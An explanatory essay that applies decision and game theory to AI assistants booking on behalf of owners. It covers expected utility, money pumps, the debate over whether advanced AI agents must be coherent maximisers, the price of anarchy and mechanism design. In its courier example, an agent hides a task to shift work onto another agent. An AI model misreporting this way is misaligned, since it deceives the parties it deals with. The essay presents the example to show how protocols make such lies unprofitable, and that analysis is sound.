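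The theorem therefore supports only one part of the argument about open systems, the use of expected utility. Once a consistent ranking is available, a designer can use the theorem to weigh uncertain outcomes. The proof applies equally to selfish and altruistic owners, so the claim that the ranking will favour one party comes from the premises about ownership and the assumption that most owners care more about their own welfare than about a stranger's.

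### Why obey the axioms?

Many people do not obey the theory's axioms. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. The encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many of the same people choose the chance at $2,500.

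The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. Independence therefore requires the same preference in both choices. If Maya has Allais's preferences, an assistant that maximises the expected utility of her money will get one of the two choices wrong by her standards.

Defenders of the theory can say that regret makes winning nothing worse after turning down a certain $2,400 than in a gamble that was always likely to fail. Describing the outcomes this way makes the preferences consistent, but the same method can make almost any preferences consistent. Others have changed the theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak, for example, replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker axiom, so that a chooser can give extra weight to avoiding bad results.

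The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can be made to lose money. Suppose an owner prefers a 7:30 table to an 8:00 one, an 8:00 table to a 9:00 one, and a 9:00 table to a 7:30 one, each strongly enough to pay £1 to switch. The owner's assistant holds the 9:00 table. A stranger's agent swaps it for the 8:00 table for £1, then swaps that for the 7:30 table for another £1, then swaps that for the original 9:00 table for a third. The assistant now has the table it started with and £3 less, and the stranger's agent can repeat the trades. Decision theorists call this a "money pump". In an open system, where anyone can join and make offers, somebody would have an incentive to run one.

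Writers on AI safety have used such cases to predict that sufficiently advanced agents will look like expected-utility maximisers. They argue that these agents will avoid dominated strategies, which an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT) argues that no theorem supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem specifies which preferences a utility function can represent, and Savage's does the same for preferences over acts. Neither theorem is about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they rest on substantive assumptions, and he thinks one of those assumptions fails in the argument for completeness.

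An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If Maya is indifferent between two identical £10 vouchers, adding £1 to either will make her prefer it. But she may also be unable to rank a quiet table at nine against a noisy one at half past seven, and taking £1 off the price of the quiet table may not change that. Thornley calls this a "preferential gap", and completeness rules it out. Even if she has to choose a table, an arbitrary choice does not show that she is indifferent.

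Somebody might be able to exploit the gap. Suppose Maya's assistant holds the quiet table. It swaps this table for the noisy one, since she does not prefer the quiet one. It then pays £1 to swap back, since she also has no preference between the noisy table and the quiet table with a £1 fee. She now has the table she started with and is £1 worse off.

Thornley points out that the assistant did not have to make both exchanges. It could follow a policy of never choosing an option that the owner likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. The assistant could still take the noisy table, but would then refuse the quiet one with the fee. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will meet, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

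The philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructed a stronger pump in which the preferences compel each step. It assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. If so, having given up the quiet table earlier cannot make it irrational to accept the same table with the fee, so the mistake must lie in the first exchange. Thornley answers that the AI argument concerns what advanced agents will actually do, and an agent can easily let what it turned down earlier guide its later choices. This objection also affects Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, because they all assume completeness.

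Critics commenting on Thornley's post found the title misleading, since the theorems plainly concern coherence in some sense. One thought completeness quite reasonable and challenged him to describe a powerful, economically useful system that lacked it and did not seem stupid. The same critic objected that few writers had claimed that advanced agents must satisfy the axioms everywhere, since violating them in a situation that never arises makes no difference. Thornley replied that he was attacking the weaker claim that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least *some* situation.

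A shared assistant partly meets the challenge. Suppose a couple tell one assistant to change their booking only if both of them prefer the new one. She prefers the quiet table, he prefers the noisy one, and a £1 difference in price wouldn't change either preference. The assistant then has a preferential gap, and a reasonable one. The rule has a drawback, which Thornley notes in a similar proposal by John Wentworth. If the couple have the quiet table and can get a better quiet table only by first switching to the noisy one, the assistant will refuse the first switch and miss the improvement.

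Thornley's account of what the theorems say is the more convincing one. His policy is less reassuring in an open marketplace, where an assistant rarely knows every future offer, but he can fairly reply that a loss caused by not knowing later offers does not necessarily mean the preferences are faulty. When owners' preferences have gaps, the advice to maximise their utility is incomplete, because no single utility function captures what they want. Even a flawless money-pump argument would not show that agents must be selfish, because it would give an altruist as much reason to be consistent as it would give a miser.

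### What the other agents will do

In Savage's theory, an agent faces states of the world that it does not control. For one owner's assistant, another owner's assistant is an unusual kind of state, because it is trying to predict what the first will do.

In the booking example this hardly matters, because aggression gains 0.8 whatever the others choose. It matters a great deal to the column player in Rosenschein and Genesereth's matrix, who gets 1 from A and 2 from B if row plays A, but 5 from A and 1 from B if row plays B. Let *q* be the probability that column gives to row playing A. Column's expected payoff is then

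*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q* from A, and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from B.

Column should play A if *q* is below 0.8 and B if it is above. Expected-utility theory gives this threshold but not the value of *q*. To predict that column will play B, we must also assume that column knows row's payoffs and is at least 80% confident that row will act on them.

Two agents can both be rational and still fail to reach an equilibrium. Suppose an Italian and a Japanese restaurant have one free table each, and two assistants can each contact only one restaurant. Each thinks it 70% likely that the other will try the Italian restaurant, so both contact the Japanese one. Each has maximised its owner's expected utility, but one gets no table and the Italian restaurant's table stays empty. In a Nash equilibrium they would have contacted different restaurants, but each would have needed a correct belief about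 what the other would do, and neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's require beliefs to be correct.

There is a further complication if the assistants are copies of the same software. Savage's sure-thing principle is only reasonable when the chooser's act does not change the probabilities of the states. If ten copies tend to reason alike, one copy's restraint is evidence that the others will be restrained too. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of the theory that evaluates each act using the probabilities conditional on that act. Suppose an assistant expects *r* of the other nine to be restrained if it is restrained itself, and *s* of them if it is aggressive. Restraint then has the higher expected payoff when

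2(*r* + 1)/10 > 2*s*/10 + 1, or *r* − *s* > 4.

So under Jeffrey's formula, an assistant that cares only about its owner should still show restraint if it expects more than four extra users to show restraint when it does. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because the assistant's choice does not affect what the others do, so they still consider aggression dominant. The four axioms do not settle the dispute because they apply to gambles with fixed probabilities.

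### Adding utilities across owners

The theorem also does not supply a measure of how well the system as a whole is doing. Suppose Maya and Tom are competing for two tables, one at half past seven and one at nine. On their 0-to-1 scales, giving Maya the earlier table yields a total of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and giving it to Tom yields 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so Maya should apparently have it. But we can multiply all of Tom's utilities by 10 without changing the preferences they represent. The totals are then 1 + 8 = 9 and 0.6 + 10 = 10.6, and Tom should have it.

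The arbitrary zero points don't affect which total is larger, since adding 5 to all of Tom's utilities raises both totals by 5. The problem is the unit. Setting everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0 doesn't solve it, because this assumes that the difference between the two matters equally to everyone. It may matter more to Tom if he is celebrating an anniversary and Maya would be almost as happy to eat at home.

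The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what it takes to define a sum. His aggregation theorem needs three conditions. Each individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. So does the ranking made by some planner or moral observer on behalf of everybody. And whenever every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the planner is too, a condition known as Pareto indifference. The planner's utility *W* must then, as Mongin (1994) states the result, take the form

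*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *b*,

with a fixed weight *a* for each individual. A stronger Pareto condition, under which making someone better off and nobody worse off is always an improvement, ensures that the weights are positive.

The reason for the addition is easiest to see with two people and a coin, in a simplified version of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof. In one gamble, heads gives both Maya and Tom a table and tails gives neither of them one. In another, heads gives a table to Maya alone and tails to Tom alone. Each of them has a 50% chance of a table in either gamble, so each is indifferent, and the planner has to be as well. If the planner's utility is 0 when neither gets a table, then

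½*W*(both) = ½*W*(Maya alone) + ½*W*(Tom alone).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of serving both diners is the sum of the values of serving each.

A planner who cares about equality may not accept that she should be indifferent between the gambles just because the diners are. The first gamble always gives Maya and Tom the same outcome, while the second always leaves exactly one of them without dinner. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles.

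The theorem also does not determine the weights. With equal weights on the 0-to-1 scales, Maya gets the earlier table. If Tom's weight is three times hers, the total is 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 when Maya gets it and 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 when Tom does, so Tom gets it. Keeney built a group utility function from different axioms, found that it explicitly required comparisons of preference between people, and discussed who should make them.

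Harsanyi (2008) thought people could compare one another's utilities reasonably well. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* gives the example of having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi proposes that differences in taste have causes, such as upbringing and experience, so one function could in principle give anyone's utility from their circumstances and psychological characteristics. We know that function only very imperfectly, so our estimates can easily be wrong, but he argues that this doesn't make them meaningless. He also thinks philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty of comparing utilities when ordinary pleasures and calamities are involved.

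Sen objected to Harsanyi that even if people's utilities can be compared well, their sum need not equal total well-being. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, as it might be for cautious people. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi by starting from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and making the substantial assumption that it extends to gambles in a way that meets his conditions. The theorem's sum is then a weighted version of the utilitarian one.

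An open system has no planner with authority to set the weights. But measuring a marketplace's success in money in effect sets them, because a rich owner's willingness to pay £50 for a table then counts for more than a poor owner's willingness to pay £10, however much each wants it.

In the booking example, universal restraint has a higher weighted total than universal aggression for any positive weights, because it gives each owner 2 instead of 1. But whether one assistant's turn to aggression raises the total depends on the weights. It gives that assistant's owner 0.8 more and each of the other nine owners 0.2 less, so the weighted total rises if that owner's weight is more than 2.25 times that of each of the others.

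## When does individual maximisation harm the whole system, and by how much?

Self-interested agents do not always harm the system as a whole. Suppose a restaurant has four free tables, ten assistants each want one, and the price of a table rises until only four assistants will pay it. Each assistant considers only what a table is worth to its own owner, yet the tables go to the four owners who will pay the most. None of the other six owners would offer enough to persuade one of the four to sell.

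The first welfare theorem, a general result in economics, gives conditions under which trade leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. It assumes that people can trade everything they care about, that nobody is big enough to influence prices, that people affect one another only through prices, and that everyone would always like a little more of something.

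To prove the theorem, suppose that dividing the same goods differently would make Maya better off and nobody worse off. Maya's new goods must cost more than she could afford at market prices, or she would have bought them. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, or they could have bought them and spent the change on something else they wanted. The new goods would then cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because they are the same goods. The theorem does not imply that total welfare is as high as possible, and it holds even if rich owners outbid poor ones for every table.

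Markets with competing sellers can still fail these conditions. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, studied companies that run language models for customers and charge for the computation used. In their example, a provider can answer with little computation or a lot, adds 25% to its costs, and serves a customer who values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. This gives the following figures per answer:

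| Computation | Accuracy | Price | Customer's gain | Provider's profit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| High | 90% | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The only rival offers the customer a gain of at most $0.38, so the customer stays in either case. The provider therefore chooses high computation, and the sum falls by $0.35. In experiments with several open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that such markets were up to 19% inefficient.

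Agents can also do well without prices if their owners want the same thing. If two friends want to eat together, neither friend's assistant has a reason to abandon a restaurant that suits them both. Such agents can still get stuck with a bad plan. In an example from Shah's *CSC304 Lecture 4*, players split the cost of a network link equally among those who use it. Suppose ten players can use a link that costs 10 or one that costs 1. If all ten use the expensive link, each pays 1, and a player who moved to the cheap link alone would also pay 1. This is an equilibrium because no player gains by switching alone, but the group pays ten times the necessary cost. Everyone would gain if they all moved to the cheap link, so a message proposing it may be enough.

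### Costs that the chooser does not count

The problem in the booking example comes from an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the chooser and that no price makes the chooser consider. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) gives this as the reason drivers who choose their own routes do not generally minimise total travel time. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise points out that when a platform running language models accepts another job, the extra load slows down everyone else's.

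An externality is harmful only if taking it into account would change the agent's choice. Suppose the better table in the booking example is worth *b* instead of 1. An assistant that turns aggressive then gains its owner *b* − 0.2 and reduces the other owners' welfare by 1.8 in total, so total welfare changes by *b* − 2. If *b* is below 0.2, even a self-interested assistant won't be aggressive. If *b* is between 0.2 and 2, each owner gains from their own assistant's aggression, but total welfare falls. If *b* is above 2, aggression raises total welfare, and all ten owners do better when every assistant is aggressive. In the original example, *b* is 1 and self-interest halves total welfare.

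The temptation also depends on the size of the group. With *n* assistants, let each receive 2*c*/*n* when *c* of them are restrained, plus 1 if it is aggressive. An assistant that turns aggressive gains 1 − 2/*n*:

| Assistants (*n*) | Gain to the one that turns aggressive | Loss to each other user | Loss to all the others | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | −1 |
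| 64 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.97 | −1 |

Each switch to aggression destroys 2 units of shared benefit whatever the size of the group, and in a group of *n* the assistant that switches bears only 1/*n* of that loss. In a group of two, it gains nothing by switching, because its share of the loss cancels the 1 unit it gets from the better table. In a group of 64, it keeps nearly all of that unit, while each of the others loses 1/32 of a unit, which they might not notice.

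The share of welfare lost does not grow, however, because everyone ends up with 1 instead of 2 in any group larger than two. This pattern depends on dividing a fixed benefit among more users. If each assistant's restraint were instead worth 0.2 to everyone regardless of group size, the temptation would stay at 0.8 and the loss would grow with the group. In a group of 64, everyone would get 1 instead of 12.8.

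### The price of anarchy on two roads

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed a standard measure of such losses, which Papadimitriou named the price of anarchy. It is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means self-interest does no harm. For payoffs, we can divide the highest possible total by the total at the worst equilibrium, which gives 20/10 = 2 in the booking example.

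The simplest case involving delays is a pair of roads that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) uses a version in which a very large number of drivers travel between two places. One road always takes an hour. The other takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The second road never takes more than an hour, so every driver can reasonably choose it, and the trip then takes everyone an hour.

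If a planner sends a fraction *x* along the variable road, the average time is

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = *x*² − *x* + 1.

The average travel time is lowest at *x* = ½, where it equals ¾ of an hour. Half the drivers still take an hour, and the others take half an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3.

A driver deciding whether to join the variable road compares its travel time, *x*, with 1, the time on the other road. But each extra driver also slows down the fraction *x* already there, which adds another *x* to the total, so a planner compares 2*x* with 1. Drivers keep joining until *x* reaches 1, while the planner would stop at ½. A toll equal to the delay each driver adds for others would make drivers stop at ½ too.

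### An extra road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road can make every journey longer. In a simple example, two routes connect a start to a finish. The upper route begins with a road that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it, and ends with a road that always takes an hour. The lower route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers divide evenly between the routes, so each journey takes ½ + 1 = 1.5 hours, which is the best average a planner could achieve.

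If a link that takes no time connects the midpoints, drivers can use the first half of the upper route and the second half of the lower one. Each of those roads takes *x* hours, which is never more than the hour taken by the road it replaces. Everyone therefore switches to the new route, *x* reaches 1 on both roads, and the journey takes 2 hours. A driver who went back to an old route would still take 1 + 1 = 2 hours. All the drivers would save half an hour if they agreed to ignore the link, but then any one of them could get there in an hour by using it.

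*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) describes Cohen and Horowitz's mechanical version of Braess's paradox, in which cutting a taut string in a system of strings and springs makes the hanging weight rise. In a shared computer network, a new shortcut could similarly harm the agents that use it. Roughgarden reports that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for choosing which links to remove from a network with linear delays can guarantee a better result than leaving every link in place.

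### How bad it can get

Braess's network has the same price of anarchy as Pigou's, since 2 ÷ 1.5 = 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is never higher than this when each road's delay is linear, meaning it has the form *ax* + *b* with neither *a* nor *b* negative. The limit holds for any number of roads, starting points and destinations.

Roughgarden gives a short proof, taken from Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses. Let *f* be the traffic on a road in equilibrium and *g* the traffic on it in the best arrangement. In equilibrium every driver is already on a fastest route. If the delays stayed at their equilibrium levels, moving drivers into the best arrangement could not save any time, so

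sum of (*af* + *b*)*f* ≤ sum of (*af* + *b*)*g*.

On each road, (*af* + *b*)*g* exceeds the total travel time in the best arrangement, (*ag* + *b*)*g*, by *a*(*f* − *g*)*g*. This excess is largest when *g* is half of *f*, where it equals *af*²/4, which is at most a quarter of the road's total travel time at equilibrium. Summed over all roads, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most the best total plus a quarter of itself, so it is at most 4/3 of the best total.

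The proof treats each driver as a negligible part of the traffic. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that the bound for linear delays rises to 5/2 when there is a finite number of users and each adds noticeably to the delay.

Steeper delays make things worse. If Pigou's variable road takes *x*^*p* hours, everyone still uses it and takes an hour, but diverting some of the drivers now saves the rest much more time. The price of anarchy becomes

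1 ÷ [1 − *p*(*p* + 1)^(−(*p* + 1)/*p*)],

which is about 1.63 for *p* = 2, 1.90 for *p* = 3 and 2.15 for *p* = 4, a common choice in models of road traffic. It grows without limit as *p* increases. Roughgarden shows that for delays that are polynomials of degree *p* with no negative coefficients, no network does worse than this pair of roads.

Delay at a server can rise more steeply than any polynomial as the load nears capacity. In the standard model, a server that can process one job per second takes an average of 1/(1 − *x*) seconds per job when *x* jobs arrive each second. Suppose 0.99 jobs arrive per second and a backup server always takes 100 seconds. If everyone uses the main server, it also averages 100 seconds, so nobody gains by switching. Sending one job in eleven to the backup would cut the main server's average to 10 seconds and the overall average to about 18, so the price of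 anarchy is 5.5. With 0.75 jobs per second and a backup that takes 4 seconds, it is only 1.5.

More capacity can make up for the lack of a planner. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, for any delays that rise continuously with traffic, selfish users never have a higher total delay than a planner routing twice as much traffic. For queues like this one, Roughgarden concludes that doubling every server's capacity and letting users choose selfishly does at least as well as perfect central control at the original capacity. A main server twice as fast would handle all 0.99 jobs per second in about one second each.

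These limits apply only to routing. If each booking assistant received 8*c*/10 instead of 2*c*/10, aggression would still gain 0.2, so everyone would still end up with 1. But if every assistant showed restraint, each owner would now get 8.

### A pool that overuse destroys

The roads in all these traffic examples survive overuse, but a fishery may not. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of a season doubles by the next, up to a maximum of 100. If ten boats take 5 tonnes each, 50 tonnes remain and grow back to 100, so they can catch 50 tonnes a year forever. If each takes 10 tonnes, they catch 100 tonnes once and nothing afterwards.

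A boat that held back while the others took all they could would lose by it. If it left 5 tonnes of fish, they would grow to 10, and the ten boats would divide them the following year, so it would get back only 1 of the 5 tonnes it gave up. As in the booking example, each unit left doubles, and the boat that left it receives 2/*n*. Emptying the lake is therefore an equilibrium, though perhaps not the only one. But here the loss builds up every year. After 20 years the careful boats have caught 1,000 tonnes and the greedy ones 100, and the ratio between the two catches has no upper limit.

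The "tragedy of the commons" usually refers to ruin of this kind. An online booking service could suffer similarly if so many assistants held unused tables that restaurants stopped taking bookings through it.

### Competition for servers

Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, use the same term for a milder problem. In their model, each user divides its computing jobs among servers of different speeds to minimise the average time its own jobs take. Kishor and Niyogi prove that selfish users put too much of the load on the faster servers and may leave idle some slower servers that a planner would use.

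In one example, two users each send 3.25 jobs per unit of time and can split them between two servers, which can process 8.5 and 0.6 jobs in that time. Both users send everything to the fast server, whereas a planner would move just under 1% of the jobs to the slow one. The average delay is only 0.4% longer under the selfish arrangement than under the planner's. In another example with a heavier load, it is 0.3% longer.

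Yet the price of anarchy in the same model has no upper limit. Kishor and Niyogi prove this with one fast server, many very slow ones and a total load close to capacity. When there are very many users, their formula gives a price of anarchy of about 3.3 with ten servers and 29 with a hundred. The users keep sending jobs to the fast server until it is as slow as the others. With ten servers, a planner would leave the fast one about five times as much spare capacity as the users do.

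### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The price of anarchy for a class of networks describes the worst network in the class, which may be very different from the one in use. Even Pigou's roads have a ratio of 4/3 only when there is exactly one unit of traffic. With half a unit or less, a planner would also send everybody down the variable road, so self-interest adds no delay. With ten units, drivers fill the variable road until it takes an hour and the rest use the other one, for a total of 10 hours. The best possible total is 9.75 hours, so the ratio is about 1.03. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic for any network with polynomial delays. In queues with a fixed capacity, by contrast, traffic cannot grow past that capacity, and the losses can be largest just below it.

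Measurements of real traffic are rare. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) uses data from sensors carried by thousands of students in Singapore to compare their journey times to school with the best times from Google's directions service. The ratio of actual to best time was between 1.11 and 1.22 overall and about 1 for public transport. For cars it was 1.40 against Google's times for heavy traffic and 1.94 against its times for light traffic. These ratios are only a rough estimate of the price of anarchy, because the fastest route for one student in existing traffic is not the same as the best arrangement for everybody, and no planner could give every driver a light-traffic journey at rush hour.

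The ratio also depends on how we compare one person's costs with another's. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) simulated 14,178 trips through a simplified map of Zurich and calculated the ratio under several assumptions about which groups' costs are comparable. The ratio varied with the assumption even without tolls, and so did the toll level at which the network looked least efficient.

The worst cases may be rare. In *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) studied games in which a limited number of agents share resources that become more costly with use. They proved that when such a game reaches the worst possible ratio, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the best arrangement. This requires the costs to balance exactly, and a small disturbance could move the agents to a better outcome.

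*How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) shows that drivers can save a lot of time by accepting slightly slower routes. In one example, drivers pass through ten of Pigou's networks in a row. Each has a constant road that always takes an hour and a variable road whose time in hours equals the fraction of drivers using it. Selfish drivers take the variable road every time and spend 10 hours. If each driver took the constant road once, with a tenth of them doing so at each stage, everyone would arrive in 9.1 hours. A driver who switched to taking the variable road every time would arrive in 9 hours, so accepting a route about 1% slower than the fastest saves everyone 9% of their travel time. The same tolerance can also make traffic worse, by a similar amount in some networks.

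The booking example does not have this fragility. Its restrained users make the service better for one another, so it falls outside the class that Hill and colleagues studied. An assistant that was the only one to switch to restraint would lose 0.8, so owners who tolerated a 1% loss would still want their assistants to be aggressive.

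## Can the rules of interaction make self-interest serve a common goal?

In the booking example, each assistant turns aggressive because the payoffs reward it. Nobody has the authority to order all ten to behave differently, but somebody may be able to change what they gain or lose by each choice. Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies such changes. A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes which moves the parties may make and what follows from them. Most game theory takes the rules as given and predicts what the parties will do, whereas mechanism design starts from the result a designer wants, such as a high total payoff, and looks for rules that will lead self-interested parties to produce it.

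Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, apply this idea to agent design. They imagine representatives of several companies agreeing on a protocol for their agents to use when scheduling appointments or sharing network traffic. This public protocol sets which deals the agents can make and how they make offers. Each company then writes its own agent's strategy in private, and nobody can compel it to take the other companies' interests into account. But the companies can choose a protocol under which the best strategy for each of them is also good for the group.

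Economists often want a mechanism to have only one equilibrium, so that they can be sure which result it will produce. Zlotkin and Rosenschein require only that a good equilibrium exist, even if there are bad ones too, because the companies at the meeting can agree on a strategy as well as a protocol. A company that joins later has the same reason to use the agreed strategy as the founders do, as long as the others are using it.

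The companies may still have to give up some efficiency for this stability. Zlotkin and Rosenschein study negotiations where one agent's actions can help or hinder another's, and they compare two mechanisms for agents that declare how much their goals are worth to them. The strict mechanism is more stable but less efficient than the tolerant one.

### Two couriers and a hidden letter

In one of their examples, two agents deliver letters and can exchange them before setting out. Suppose the post office and seven addresses lie on a ring, each one unit from the next, with the addresses numbered 1 to 7 clockwise from the post office. Maya's courier has letters for addresses 1 and 5, and Tom's has one for address 4. Working alone, each would travel 8 units, Maya's by going all the way round and Tom's by going halfway and back.

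A single trip round the ring passes every address, so one courier can deliver all three letters while the other stays at the post office. If both declare their letters honestly, they toss a coin to decide who goes, and each expects to travel 4 units.

Now suppose Maya's courier hides the letter for address 1 and declares only the letter for address 5. Address 5 is 3 units away by the shorter route, so the courier appears to need a trip of only 6 units. Under the original protocol, a deal divides the declared letters between the couriers, and neither has to accept a deal that makes it travel further than it would alone. Maya's courier can therefore refuse the 8-unit trip. Tom's courier has to travel 8 units anyway, so it takes both declared letters. Maya's courier then delivers the hidden letter to address 1 and returns, travelling 2 units instead of an expected 4.

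The remedy is an "all-or-nothing" deal, in which one courier takes every declared letter and a weighted coin decides which courier goes. The couriers set the weights to maximise the product of their expected savings, a standard rule in bargaining theory. Let *p* be the probability that Maya's courier makes the trip. If both are honest, Maya's courier expects to save 8 − 8*p* and the other expects to save 8*p*, so the product is highest when *p* is ½. If Maya's courier hides its letter, its declared saving falls to 6 − 8*p*, and the product is highest when *p* is 3/8.

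The lie has made the long trip less likely, but the hidden letter still needs delivering. If Maya's courier loses the toss, it travels 8 units and delivers that letter on the way. If it wins, it has to make the 2-unit trip to address 1. It therefore expects to travel

3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units,

which is more than the 4 units it would have expected by being honest.

When tasks never take more work together than separately, an agent never gains by hiding one under an all-or-nothing deal, but it sometimes gains by inventing one. A courier that claims a letter it does not have may win the toss and then have to hand that letter to the courier making the round. This would expose the lie, so a large enough penalty deters it. But a courier can also write a real letter on the spot to a convenient address, and nobody can prove that it was not there all along. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that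 all-or-nothing deals make every such lie pointless only in a narrower class of problems, where adding tasks to a long list never adds more work than adding them to a shorter list contained in it. Sending faxes to a list of cities belongs to this class if the only work counted is making each connection, but delivering letters around a town generally does not.

### An auction that rewards honest bids

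Suppose three assistants want the only fast slot on a server, and it is worth 10, 7 and 4 to their respective owners. The first owner would benefit most, but the operator does not know these values. If the operator gives the slot free to whoever claims to value it most, all three assistants will exaggerate. If the winner pays its own bid, each assistant will bid less than its owner's value and try to guess the others' bids. The first might bid 6 to save money and lose to a bid of 6.50 from the second.

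In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, the first assistant pays 7 for a slot worth 10 to its owner, so the owner gains 3.

No assistant can do better by misreporting the slot's value to its owner. Let *v* be that value and *h* the highest bid from anyone else.

- If *v* is above *h*, an honest bid wins and gains *v* − *h*. Any other winning bid gains the same amount, because the price is still *h*, and a losing bid gains nothing.
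- If *v* is below *h*, an honest bid loses and costs nothing. The assistant could win only by bidding above *h*, and would then pay more than the slot is worth.

The first assistant could bid 8 or 800 and still pay 7, but if it bid 6, it would give up its gain of 3. The second would have to bid more than 10 to win, and would then lose 3. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, so no assistant needs to study its rivals. A mechanism is "incentive-compatible" if each party does best by reporting its preferences truthfully.

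The auction gives the auctioneer no such reason to be honest. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that when bids are sealed, the auctioneer can overstate the second-highest. In this example, it could claim a bid of 9.90 and keep an extra 2.90. They describe a scheme by Hsu and Soo in which the bidders post encrypted bids and one of them, chosen at random, acts as auctioneer, using a key that only lets it compare the bids. The two highest bidders can then check the result.

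### Charging each party for its effect on the others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to choices of any kind. Each party reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it. The mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each party pays

(the highest total the others could have had without it) − (the total the others get in the chosen outcome).

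In the auction for one slot, the other two assistants could have had a total value of 7 if the winner had not taken part. They get 0 when it does, so the winner pays 7. The losers pay nothing because the outcome would be the same without them.

The formula also covers sales of several items. Suppose there are two slots, and Maya would pay up to 7 for the first, Tom up to 7 for the second, and Ravi up to 10 for the pair but nothing for one alone. The best outcome gives Maya and Tom a slot each, for a total value of 14. Without Maya, the best outcome would give Ravi both slots, for a total of 10. With her, the others' total is only Tom's 7, so she pays the difference, 10 − 7 = 3. Tom also pays 3, by the same calculation.

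To see why honesty is dominant, subtract a party's payment from the value it receives. Its final payoff is

(its own value + the others' total in the chosen outcome) − (the others' best total without it).

The last term does not depend on anything the party reports, so the party can only try to make the first part as large as possible. That part is the total for the whole group, which the mechanism maximises if the party reports its true value. The payment thus gives each self-interested agent the same objective as the group, much like a toll equal to the cost of the delay each driver causes others.

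VCG has drawbacks even when every agent behaves as the theory assumes, and one is the money it collects from them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe earlier work in which agents voted on joint plans using a version of VCG called the Clarke tax. The tax had to leave the system, so the agents as a group lost whatever they paid.

A second drawback is the amount of computation required. Twenty slots can form more than a million bundles. The operator has to find the best division of the slots among the bidders, then repeat the search with each winner left out, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general. Settling for a reasonably good division can weaken the incentive to bid honestly, because the argument for honesty assumes that the mechanism finds the best one. A bidder that expects the mechanism to miss the best division may gain by misreporting its values to steer the mechanism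 toward it.

### A contract for the booking service

A simpler mechanism is enough for the booking service, because everyone knows the payoffs. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a contract as payments between the players that depend on their actions and add up to zero. Suppose the ten owners sign a contract that charges any aggressive assistant a fee *F*, divided equally among the other nine. An assistant's share of the others' fees does not depend on its own choice, so switching to aggression now gains it 0.8 − *F*.

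With any fee above 0.8, restraint is the dominant strategy, so the only equilibrium is one in which every assistant is restrained and nobody pays the fee. If the fee is 1, for example, a lone aggressive assistant gets 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 it would get by staying restrained.

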